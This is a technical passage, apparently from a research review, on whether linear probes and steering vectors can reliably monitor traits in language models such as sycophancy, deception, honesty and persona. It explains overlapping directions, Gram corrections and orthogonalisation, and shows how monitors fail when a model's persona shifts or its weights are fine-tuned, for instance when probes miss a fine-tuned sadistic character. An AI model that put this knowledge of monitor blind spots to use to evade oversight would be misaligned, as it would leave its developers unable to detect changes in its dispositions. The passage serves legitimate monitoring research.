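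A probe has to be tested on new questions, not just new replies to the same questions. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a difference of means separated 52 replies to 13 questions with an AUROC of 0.81. When the researchers tested each question with a direction built from the other questions, the AUROC fell to 0.53. With 1,536 numbers in each activation and only 52 replies, a difference of means can separate almost any labels, including random ones.

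They then used a larger sample and repeated the analysis with shuffled labels to see what chance would produce. Qwen's AUROC was 0.582, just above its chance threshold of 0.574, and Llama-3.2-1B's was 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581. Both were far below the 0.70 minimum the researchers had set in advance for a useful direction. The same method perfectly detected whether the user had objected at all, so it could find a strong direction when one existed.

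This negative result applies only to the last token before the reply. Luikham's probes for spontaneous deception were also close to chance there, with an accuracy of 53.0% averaged over the two classes, but reached 93.4% on the reply itself. A capitulation direction might likewise appear only once the model has started to answer. By then, the activations contain what the model has just written, so the probe may add little to a judge that reads the text.

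By these standards, the split between agreement and praise has the best support, although praise still needs a test on natural conversations. The split between facts and opinions is well supported in Llama but not in Gemma. For the 16 kinds of deception, Natarajan and colleagues tested prediction but not steering. Luikham steered with fabrication and omission directions, and each changed the matching kind of deception, but the main results do not show whether it also changed the other kind.

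A developer would have to repeat both tests on the model to be monitored. Even the behaviour can differ between models of similar size. In Aamir and Bin Adil's experiment, Qwen gave up correct answers more often when the user asked whether it was sure (49.7%) than when the user claimed to be upset (37.7%). Llama did the reverse, at 37.8% and 52.4%.

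## Interpreting readings from correlated directions

Even when two labels warrant separate directions, the directions may overlap, so a change along one also moves the reading on the other. A developer who sees both readings rise may conclude that two traits have changed when only one has. A simple correction for this overlap amplifies noise and can make a trait whose reading rose appear to have fallen.

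### One change, two readings

The honesty and kindness directions in the earlier PCA example were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. Suppose training moves a model's activation by 1 along the honesty direction. The honesty reading rises by 1, and the kindness reading rises by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, although the whole change was along honesty.

To undo the overlap, we write the change as an amount c₁ of the honesty direction, plus an amount c₂ of the kindness direction, plus a remainder at right angles to both. The remainder adds nothing to either reading, so:

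honesty reading = c₁ + 0.6 c₂

kindness reading = 0.6 c₁ + c₂

In matrix form this is r = Gc, where r is the list of readings, c is the list of coefficients and G is the Gram matrix. Multiplying the readings by the inverse of G gives the coefficients, c = G⁻¹r. For the readings (1, 0.6):

c₁ = (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.64 / 0.64 = 1

c₂ = (0.6 − 0.6 × 1) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0 / 0.64 = 0

The coefficients (1, 0) correctly place the whole change along honesty.

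Trait directions can overlap substantially in practice. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) built directions for the Big Five, five broad traits that many psychologists use to describe personality. The cosine between openness and extraversion was 0.68. If a model moved by 1 along only the openness direction, its readings would be 1 for openness, 0.68 for extraversion, 0.37 for agreeableness, 0.33 for conscientiousness and −0.48 for neuroticism. Someone who took the labels at face value would think the model had also become more sociable, kinder, more diligent and less anxious.

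The overlap can be larger. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.87 between the directions for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs in Llama 2 7B. The cosine can also be negative. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports −0.45 between concise and expert tones in a small Llama model, so a shift towards concise replies would look like a loss of expert tone.

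### The cost of the correction

Suppose the readings are (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0.6). The coefficients become:

c₁ = (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.64 = 1.09

c₂ = (0.5 − 0.6 × 1) / 0.64 = −0.16

The kindness reading rose by 0.5, but its coefficient is negative because a change of 1 along honesty alone would have raised the reading by 0.6. With this overlap, the coefficient is negative whenever the kindness reading rises by less than 0.6 times the rise in the honesty reading. A developer who looked only at coefficients would report that the model had become less kind, although its activation had moved in the kind direction.

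When the directions overlap more, a small change in one reading can change the coefficients a lot. At a cosine of 0.95, readings of (1, 0.9) give coefficients of 1.49 and −0.51, an apparent trade-off between the traits. Raising the second reading to 1 makes both coefficients 0.51, an equal rise in both traits.

Noise in the readings has the same effect. Independent noise of variance σ² in every dimension gives the readings a covariance of σ²G, as random drift does, and gives the coefficients a covariance of σ²G⁻¹. For two directions with cosine c, the standard deviation of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − c²) times that of a reading. The last column of the table gives the factor by which a developer would need to multiply the number of independent measurements to restore the original precision.

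| Cosine | Growth in noise | Measurements needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 0.60 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.87 | 2.03 | 4.1 |
| 0.95 | 3.20 | 10.3 |

These figures assume that both readings come from the same activations. The readings then share some noise, which cancels when the correction subtracts one from the other. If a developer measured honesty on one set of prompts and kindness on another, no noise would cancel, and the correction would multiply the noise by 1.8 at a cosine of 0.6 and by 14 at 0.95.

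The errors in the two coefficients also have a correlation of −c. When the honesty estimate is too high, the kindness estimate therefore tends to be too low, so noise alone can look like a conflict between the two virtues.

With more than two traits, the growth depends on the whole Gram matrix. For the Big Five cosines of Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, it would range from 1.20 times for conscientiousness to 1.53 times for openness. The Gram matrix for the 171 emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no inverse because the vectors add up to zero. Adding the same number to all 171 coefficients therefore gives the same change, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the same readings.

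One compromise is to shrink the cosines in G before inverting it. Shrinking a cosine of 0.95 by a tenth, to 0.855, multiplies the noise by 1.2 instead of 3.2. But some of the overlap remains, so a pure change of 1 in honesty gives coefficients of 0.70 for honesty and 0.35 for the other trait.

### What a coefficient depends on

A reading is the full distance that the activation moved along a direction. A coefficient is the amount of that direction needed, along with the others, to rebuild the change. The kindness reading indicates whether the model has moved towards the kind examples, while the kindness coefficient indicates whether it moved further that way than the change in honesty would predict. In the example with readings (1, 0.5), the model moved towards the kind examples, but no further than the change in honesty would predict.

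A coefficient therefore depends on which other traits are on the list. Suppose a developer adds a direction for candour, which has a cosine of 0.6 with honesty and 0 with kindness, and the change with readings of 1 for honesty and 0.6 for kindness has a candour reading of 0.9. Adding candour changes the coefficients for honesty and kindness from 1 and 0 to 0.36 and 0.39, and candour's own coefficient is 0.69. Kindness now seems to have risen, although the activation and the first two readings are the same as before.

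Ogasawara and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier steering method, which rescales the steering vectors as a group, so that adding one trait changes how strongly the others steer. Their own method multiplies activations by an inverse matrix, much like the Gram correction, and its coordinates also depend on the list of traits.

Researchers can replace the directions with orthogonal ones instead of correcting the readings. The sequential method, Gram–Schmidt, keeps the first direction and subtracts from each later one whatever it shares with those before it. If honesty comes first, the kindness direction becomes (0, 1). If kindness comes first, the honesty direction becomes (0.8, −0.6). The symmetric method treats all the directions alike by multiplying them by G^(−1/2). Nghiem and colleagues used it in one of their tests of fine-tuning drift. The table applies each method to the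 two changes above.

| Method | First change: honesty | First change: kindness | Second change: honesty | Second change: kindness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original readings | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Inverse Gram matrix | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.09 | −0.16 |
| Sequential, honesty first | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.13 |
| Sequential, kindness first | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Symmetric | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.20 |

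In the second change, kindness falls under two of these methods and rises under the other three. Changing only the order can reverse its sign.

Making the directions orthogonal reduces the signal instead of amplifying the noise. If the honesty direction is kept and kindness is made orthogonal to it, a change of 1 along the original kindness direction moves the new kindness reading by only 0.8. This hurts detection as much as keeping the signal at 1 and multiplying the noise by 1.25.

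Order also matters when researchers steer a model along correlated directions. Ogasawara and colleagues moved an activation to a chosen position along one direction and then along a second, and the second move partly undid the first. They measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the strength of the other. For strongly overlapping pairs, the average variation was 0.98 when they set the measured trait first and 0.36 when they set it last. In their corrected coordinates it was 0.83 in either order, so the correction removed the dependence on order but weakened control over the trait set last.

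### Overlapping directions and correlated readings

Papers often call the cosine between two directions a correlation. The correlation between two readings across a set of inputs is a different quantity, because it also depends on how the activations vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the readings on directions a and b is:

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This equals the cosine only in special cases, such as when activations vary independently and equally in every dimension.

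Orthogonal directions can give strongly correlated readings. Suppose honesty is the direction (1, 0), calm is (0, 1), and four inputs produce the activations (3, 2), (2, 3), (−3, −2) and (−2, −3). The cosine between the directions is 0, but the correlation between the readings is 24/26, or 0.92, because the inputs that raise one reading also raise the other.

Directions with a positive cosine can also give uncorrelated readings. The honesty and kindness directions have a cosine of 0.6, but the activations (4, −3), (−4, 3), (0, 5) and (0, −5) give the readings (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4), which have zero correlation.

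The Gram matrix of orthogonal directions is the identity, so the correction does not change their readings. Readings can therefore still rise together after a developer corrects for overlap, as sadness and warmth might in conversations about bereavement. Publishing the cosines alongside the correlations would help readers tell whether readings correlate because their directions overlap or because the inputs raise several at once. This could be done, for instance, for the deception probes that Natarajan and colleagues grouped.

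### Steering along overlapping directions

If two directions overlap, steering along one might also produce some of the other's behaviour. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (*PERSONA*, 2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-7B with ten persona vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait. They describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal, but several cosines were large, including 0.751 between calm and dependable, −0.714 between calm and careless, and 0.601 between nervous and careless.

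Steering with the nervous vector raised the judge's score for nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100 and the score for carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2, so the side effect was 18% as large as the main effect. At half that strength, the nervous vector raised carelessness by 7.7 points and the careless vector raised it by 81.0, more than ten times as much, even though the cosine between the two vectors is 0.6. A cosine is a poor guide to the size of a behavioural side effect because the vectors may differ in length and the scores do not rise in proportion to the steering strength.

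The same two vectors had opposite effects on safety. On a set of harmful requests, the unsteered model gave unsafe answers 25.3% of the time. Steering with the careless vector raised this rate to 29.1%, while the nervous vector lowered it to 21.1%. These differences are small, and Feng and colleagues give no margins of error. If they are real, a "careless" alarm could go off because a model had become more nervous, even though that change made it safer.

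Feng and colleagues argue that side effects are at least predictable. Steering with the inventive and nervous vectors together gave a carelessness score of 11.2, exactly the baseline plus the effect of each vector alone. This result comes from a single combination at moderate strength.

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested whether removing the overlap between trait directions removes the side effects of steering. They steered Llama-3-8B up and down along each Big Five direction and had a judge score the answers for all five traits from 1 to 5. With the original directions, the targeted trait changed by 3.08 points on average, and the largest side effect was also 3.08. After symmetric orthogonalisation, the targeted trait changed by 3.14 and the largest side effect was 2.86. Steering openness still raised extraversion by 3.0 points and lowered neuroticism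 by 3.0.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim conclude that making trait directions geometrically independent does not make the traits behave independently. However, the symmetric method makes the new directions orthogonal to one another, not to the original directions of the other traits. In the two-trait example, the new honesty direction still has a cosine of 0.32 with the original kindness direction. The new Big Five directions also kept 83% to 94% of their original signal, so steering with them should have effects similar to steering with the originals. The judge may also make the traits look linked, since a lively answer can score higher on both openness and extraversion.

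The sequential method seemed to do more damage. In Llama, steering towards conscientiousness lowered it by 3.0 points, and steering towards extraversion lowered it by 3.1. The software may have returned some directions with the opposite sign, as standard routines for this calculation can. This is a more likely cause than the order of the traits, which is Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim's explanation, because subtracting shared parts cannot reverse a direction. Whatever remains has a positive cosine with the original, but their lowest figure for retained signal is −1.00, an exact reversal. The same method did not reverse either trait in Ministral-8B.

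Orthogonalised directions may steer less well in other ways. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues report that steering dropped substantially when they made all five directions orthogonal, but they give no figures. They think the shared parts are necessary for coherent text, so they orthogonalised only the pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim found that steering still worked but the answers became less fluent. When they steered towards extraversion, fluency fell from 4.9 to as low as 3.8 out of 5. However, they took the original fluency scores from the earlier paper, and the fluency scores for openness fell about as much after partial orthogonalisation as after full. Some of the drop may therefore come from differences between the two experiments.

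Reducing the overlap between trait directions can help when steering several traits at once. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers for the Big Five one after another, each on activations that the earlier ones had already shifted. This greatly reduced the cosines between the classifiers' directions. They then tried to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time.

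| Steering | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Classifiers trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Classifiers trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The classifiers trained in sequence moved every trait further and harmed the text less. But they were also trained on shifted activations, which may have helped more than the reduced overlap. The comparison does not include classifiers that Hoppe and colleagues had only made orthogonal.

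All these experiments measure steering. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for steering a concept is often not the best one for reading it, so the experiments do not show whether orthogonalised directions give better or worse readings.

### Contaminated data or a shared component

Trait directions can overlap because the examples used to build them mix two traits, or because the model uses one component for both. The first case calls for better examples. In the second, orthogonalising the directions would be a mistake because it would remove part of what the traits consist of.

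Warmth and sycophancy are a good test case because a therapy chatbot should be warm without agreeing with everything. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy in Llama 2 7B while raising warmth, and measured how often the model preferred the answer that showed each trait.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth | 51.5% | 30.0% |
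| The same, with orthogonalised directions | 51.5% | 42.0% |

Orthogonalising the directions recovered 12 points of warmth at the same level of sycophancy, but warmth was still 19.5 points below its starting level. When Ogasawara and colleagues plotted their training examples along the two directions, the region for warm but not sycophantic answers was nearly empty, and orthogonalising cannot add the missing examples. They believe some examples showed both traits, although they had designed each to show only one.

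The Gram correction is accurate only if the estimated directions are accurate, and it can make contamination worse when they are not. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) for honesty and (0, 1) for kindness, but the kind examples were also more honest than the unkind ones, so the difference of means for kindness was (0.6, 0.8). A pure increase of 1 in kindness then gives readings of 0 for honesty and 0.8 for kindness, which are nearly right. The corrected coefficients are −0.75 and 1.25, which falsely indicate a large fall in honesty.

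If the overlap is real, the correction can hide a change that appears in every reading. Suppose seven trait directions have pairwise cosines of 0.6 because they share a component, and only that component increases. All seven readings rise equally. In this case, the correction divides each reading by 1 + 6 × 0.6 = 4.6 and multiplies its noise by 1.47, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of about 6.8.

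Some evidence points to a shared component. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five vectors for a model's behavior as an agent. All five mainly made the model act more autonomously and defer less to the user. The vectors for persistence and for handling risk changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but their own targets by only 0.52 and 0.40. The labels still carried some information, since steering towards autonomy led the model to run code in 48% of its actions, and steering towards tool use led it to search the web in 88%. Autonomy and deference were both measured by how often the model asked the user a question, so their changes are not separate findings.

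Feng and colleagues also regard the overlap as real, and attribute it to stereotypes the model learned from text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable. Alternatively, calm and dependable may both describe the default assistant, while nervous and careless describe departures from it. Before steering, the model scored 96.1 for calm and 93.5 for dependable, but 13.0 for nervous and 2.8 for careless. If so, the shared component might be close to the Assistant Axis. Subtracting that axis from the ten vectors and recomputing the cosines would test this.

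Two behaviours can also be linked even when their directions don't overlap. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictitious characters with two unrelated behaviours. One character explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Training alone did not make the model do either. But when the researchers steered the trained model towards the duck style, it discouraged friendships in up to 70% of its replies. The same steering did not have this effect on the model when it had not been trained on the documents.

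They next removed the friendship direction from the steering vector, so the two no longer overlapped. The model still discouraged friendships in up to 60% of replies. For two other characters, the corresponding rates went from 90% to 80% and from 60% to 70%. These are the highest rates across many layers and steering strengths, so the small differences mean little. The link probably arises in later layers, where the model can turn one behaviour's activation into the other's. A zero cosine at the monitored layer therefore does not guarantee that a change in one trait will not affect the other.

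Warmth and sycophancy may be linked in both ways. Hahm and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, so the mixed examples cannot be the whole explanation. Broad labels may also add to the overlap. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) point out that each Big Five trait combines many different items, and that two traits can share a few items even if most of the others are unrelated.

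A developer can separate these explanations by collecting examples of all four combinations of warmth and sycophancy, including answers that are warm and critical and answers that are cold and flattering. If the cosine falls when the directions are computed from equal numbers of each, the correlation came from the original data. If it stays high, steering along the shared part alone should change both behaviours, and steering along the remainder of either direction should change only one. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) suggests extracting a direction for a combination of traits directly. A developer could build one from warm, critical answers instead of combining separate directions for warmth and sycophancy, but this would require the examples that Ogasawara and colleagues lacked.

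## Whether a trait label identifies one direction

Corrections for overlap take the trait directions as given, but researchers who change the prompts or the method often get a different direction for the same trait. They usually defend a direction by showing that steering along it produces the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this evidence cannot single out one direction, because many different vectors steer a model in the same way.

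### The argument from directions without effect

Steering adds αv to an activation, where v is the steering vector and α is its strength. The later layers turn the result into logits, the scores from which the model picks its next token. The argument starts from the premise that, when steering is weak, the logits change in proportion to it:

change in logits ≈ α J v

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of each entry of the activation on each logit. The next premise is that some directions have no such effect, so that Jw = 0 for some vector w. Adding w to the steering vector then makes no difference:

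J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

If moving along a direction w doesn't change the model's output, then adding any multiple of w to a steering vector gives another vector that steers the model in the same way. There are infinitely many such vectors, and we can't tell them apart by observing only the output. Testing more prompts doesn't help if w has no effect on any of them.

The argument is valid, but it is less clear that language models have many directions like w. J has one row per vocabulary token, far more rows than an activation has entries, so its shape does not guarantee that any direction has zero effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and w must have no effect on any of them.

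Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of ineffective directions from activations rather than from J. Over 200 prompts, the activations varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 of the 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. They assume the remaining dimensions don't affect the output. They put these at about 94% and 86–88% of the total, but their formula gives over 98% and 93–94%; they seem to have divided by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions. However, a model may respond strongly to a push along a dimension that its activations rarely use, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the dimensions with little variation are the ones that don't affect the output. If they recorded one activation per prompt, 200 prompts could show variation in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would have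 looked unused whatever their effect on the output.

### Tests on five traits

They then tested the claim on steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, each a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts. They added a random vector of length 1 to each steering vector, at right angles to it, and used existing text classifiers to score the model's replies to 100 new prompts. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and regard anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average d over ten random additions was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait in both models.

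This result is hard to interpret because the steering vectors were not scaled to length 1 and the paper does not give their lengths, so readers cannot tell how far the additions turned them. If a steering vector has length 10, adding a vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees, and two vectors that similar would steer alike in almost any model. If it has length 1, the addition turns it by 45 degrees, and the result means much more.

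A small difference between two effects may also mean that both effects are small. If steering raised formality by only 0.15 standard deviations, an unsteered model would differ from the steered one by less than 0.2 and so count as equivalent under this test. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors shift behaviour, and they plot scores for steering strengths from 0 to 3, but they give no d for steering against no steering. The sample is also small. With 100 independent replies on each side, the 95% interval around d extends about 0.28 either way, which is wider than the range they call negligible.

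Some of their other results don't fit the claim. When they tried 50 random additions per trait, the average d exceeded 0.2 in three of ten cases. When they tested several kinds of prompts, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the kind used to build the vectors. They attribute this to the higher variance of the classifiers' scores for these traits, but d divides by the standard deviation, so extra variance should lower d.

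A separate test used additions as long as the steering vector itself and measured how far the logits moved.

| Trait | Qwen: steering | Qwen: addition | Llama: steering | Llama: addition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

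The additions moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering did, so they had a substantial effect. If only 139 of Qwen's dimensions affected the output, and all did so equally, a random vector would have moved the logits about a quarter as far as a vector lying entirely within those dimensions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a random vector disturbed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. The ratio of the first disturbance to the second was 0.47 to 0.73. Geometry explains most of this, because replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular one. That predicts a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, as we would expect if steering moves the logits more than a random vector does.

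The logit results are compatible with the weaker claim that many vectors could have the same effect on a trait score while differing in their other effects. Adding a random vector changes the output but does not consistently make it more or less formal, so a formality classifier may not detect the change.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each difference of means with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d never exceeded 0.26 in magnitude. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so that cosine could as easily have been 0.54. The component may also reflect the prompts' subject or format, so it is not a second estimate of the trait. If steering with v and with −v also gave a d below 0.2, the test would be too weak to detect steering at all.

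Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that one label fits several directions in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B from multiple-choice questions, using seven types of prompt that differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer. Vectors built from the same questions with different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Vectors from all seven types made the intended answers more likely on average than they were without steering, and no type was clearly the best.

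These vectors were still not interchangeable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis on the same experiments, reports that the effects of many prompt types correlated above 0.8 with one another across behaviours. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative. Average steering success therefore can't identify one direction, but comparing effects on individual questions can show that two vectors do different things.

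### Same steering, different readings

Two vectors that steer identically can still disagree as monitors. Take the honesty direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example and suppose activations have a third entry with no effect on the output. Then v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v + w = (0.6, 0.8, 1) steer alike. If training changes the activation by Δ = (1, 0, −2), their readings are:

Δ · v = 0.6

Δ · (v + w) = Δ · v + Δ · w = 0.6 − 2 = −1.4

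One monitor indicates a rise in honesty and the other a fall. Scaling the second vector to length 1 changes its reading to −0.99, but the monitors still conflict. Most of the second monitor's reading comes from an entry that does not affect behaviour, so that monitor is misleading here, but no steering experiment would reveal the problem.

The size of the disagreement depends on how much activations vary along w. If they never do, Δ · w is zero and the monitors agree. Venkatesh and Kurapath counted dimensions along which activations hardly vary, so vectors that differ only there would give nearly the same readings on similar prompts. Dimensions along which activations vary without affecting the output are a bigger problem for a monitor, but Venkatesh and Kurapath did not measure those. Billa's result for early layers, where a classifier could detect a concept but steering had no effect, suggests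 that such dimensions exist. Fine-tuning might also move activations along dimensions where they did not vary before.

### Directions that depend on the character

Researchers usually extract trait vectors from a model's default assistant character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that the same trait, such as assertiveness, produced a different vector when prompts gave the model other personas. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and they corresponded to differences in steered behaviour and in how well probes worked. According to the paper, probes and steering vectors may therefore work less well as a model moves away from the default assistant.

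*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a probe for one property, the model's preferences among tasks, carries over between personas. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, converted the choices into a score for each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from activations. For the default assistant, the probe's predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual scores. They applied the same probe to six prompted personas, including a sadistic character whose preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. The probe still predicted this character's preferences with a correlation of 0.24. A probe that only reproduced the assistant's preferences could not have done this, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variance.

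Probes were also biased towards the persona that supplied their training data. Across 30 pairings of personas other than the assistant, a probe's predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it was trained on, and at 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations it was reading. A monitor trained on the assistant may therefore partly indicate what the assistant would have preferred, even when the model has taken on another persona.

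The probes trained separately on each of the seven characters had an average cosine of only 0.09. Gilg and colleagues caution against concluding that each character has its own preference mechanism, because probes with a low cosine can still give similar readings. *Many Are My Names* (2026) also found a mixture of shared and separate parts. In a small Gemma model, role-played personas kept a core of sparse-autoencoder features associated with the assistant and added features of their own through the layers.

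Even a direction that carries over may change its meaning. Under the default assistant, Gilg and colleagues' probe scored replies to harmful requests 4.52 points below replies to benign ones, but under the sadistic persona it scored them 1.15 points above. The probe seems to measure what the current character favours, so a developer who had learned to treat high scores as harmless would be wrong once the character changed. The clear reversal occurred only in Gemma, at the end of the model's reply, while in Qwen-3.5-122B the gap only narrowed.

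*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that models may represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This happened to information relevant to the conversation, while generic facts mostly kept their representation. A test on general knowledge could therefore miss the change.

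This dependence matters most when the model's character has changed, which is what a monitor of dispositions is supposed to detect. Developers mostly test a trait direction while the model still behaves like the assistant and there is little to detect. If the reading stays flat after the character changes, the trait could be absent, or the new character could express it along another direction.

Changing a model's weights may cause larger failures than prompting does. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist and found almost no transfer. The assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. Separate probes for the two reached 0.94 and 0.71, so each model's preferences were readable. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the original model's probe predicted the preferences of all 11 fine-tuned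 characters, including a misaligned one, better than the original model's preferences alone did. Nghiem and colleagues' fixed directions also detected misalignment even after training on bad advice.

A summary axis has the same weakness. If fine-tuning changes the default assistant or the role-played characters, an Assistant Axis rebuilt by the method of Lu and colleagues may point in a different direction, as it did when the language of the prompts changed. A new default character could also differ from the old one only in directions perpendicular to the original axis, which would leave the reading unchanged. The axis has a somewhat easier task than a trait direction because it only has to detect that the model has left its default character, while a dishonesty reading must still measure dishonesty after that happens.

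### What predicts reliable steering

Some behaviours fit a single direction better than others. In experiments by Braun and colleagues, steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably.

One measure is directional agreement. For each question, the researchers subtracted the activation for the opposing answer from the activation for the matching answer. They then took the cosine between this difference and the average difference, which is the steering vector. Suppose two questions give the differences (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their average is (4, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.8 with it. If the differences are instead (3, 4) and (3, −4), the average shrinks to (3, 0) and the cosines fall to 0.6.

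When all the differences are equally long, the average cosine equals the length of the steering vector divided by the length of one difference. Braun found that individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. These ratios correspond to average cosines of roughly 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least, so even the best vectors were a loose summary of their examples.

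The other predictor is separability, or how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the steering vector. Braun measures it as:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻))

If both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. This measure matters for monitoring because it describes how well the readings distinguish the two groups. Trained classifiers separated the groups with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that steered poorly. However, with only 1,000 activations of 4,096 entries each, a classifier can separate the groups under almost any labels.

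High agreement can also come from the prompts. When the positive and negative prompts contained opposing instructions and no answer, most vectors built from just ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full data. Reaching this level with the standard prompts took about 150 pairs. Yet the vectors built from instructions did not steer more reliably, perhaps because the differences within their pairs reflect the instruction more consistently than the behaviour. The comparison may put these vectors at a slight disadvantage, because the test questions used the standard format.

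All of this evidence is correlational and comes from one model answering multiple-choice questions. Low agreement is still a useful sign that a label covers several things, and measuring agreement takes little compute once the activations are recorded.

### Checks that support a label

A developer can start by extracting the direction again with new prompts. Interpreting the cosine between the old and new directions requires a baseline, which the developer can get by repeating the extraction on other samples of the original type of prompt. In Braun and colleagues' data, such repeats had cosines above 0.99 with 200 to 500 examples, so a cosine of 0.5 between prompt types would be due to the change in prompts rather than sampling noise. Gilg and colleagues left out each of five task sources in turn and obtained cosines of 0.71 to 0.96 with their original probe.

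The new prompts should include other characters. Gilg and colleagues raised the average correlation on unseen personas from 0.49 to 0.71 by training on four personas instead of one, with the total number of training tasks fixed at 2,000. A developer could also rebuild the direction at a late checkpoint during fine-tuning, since Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their persona vectors survive fine-tuning. A failed extraction, such as that of the "evil" direction in gpt-oss-20b, does not by itself refute a label.

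Agreement between methods is further support if both target the trait. For monitoring, the correlation between their readings on the inputs the developer plans to monitor is more useful than the cosine between their directions. Inputs on which the methods disagree are worth checking by hand.

The most demanding check is whether readings predict behaviour on inputs from a different source. The classifier for lasting emotions passed a test on dialogues like its training data but failed on ordinary documents. Deception probes can learn to detect system prompts. Gilg and colleagues tested their probe on whole topics left out of its training, and the correlation fell only from 0.87 to 0.83 in Gemma and from 0.94 to 0.87 in Qwen. A probe trained on a separate model's representation of the task text predicted the preferences less well, so the tested models' activations added information beyond the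 wording of the task.

They also changed the preference while keeping the task fixed. They gave the model a ten-sentence biography and altered one sentence, for example from a fascination with talks about AI to a dislike of them. Among 50 tasks, the probe's reading changed most on the one matching that sentence in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. A probe that responded only to the task could not have produced this result. But the Qwen probe was the one that failed on the fine-tuned sadist, so a developer who wants to monitor training has to repeat the check on models whose weights have changed.

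## False findings when many directions are read at once

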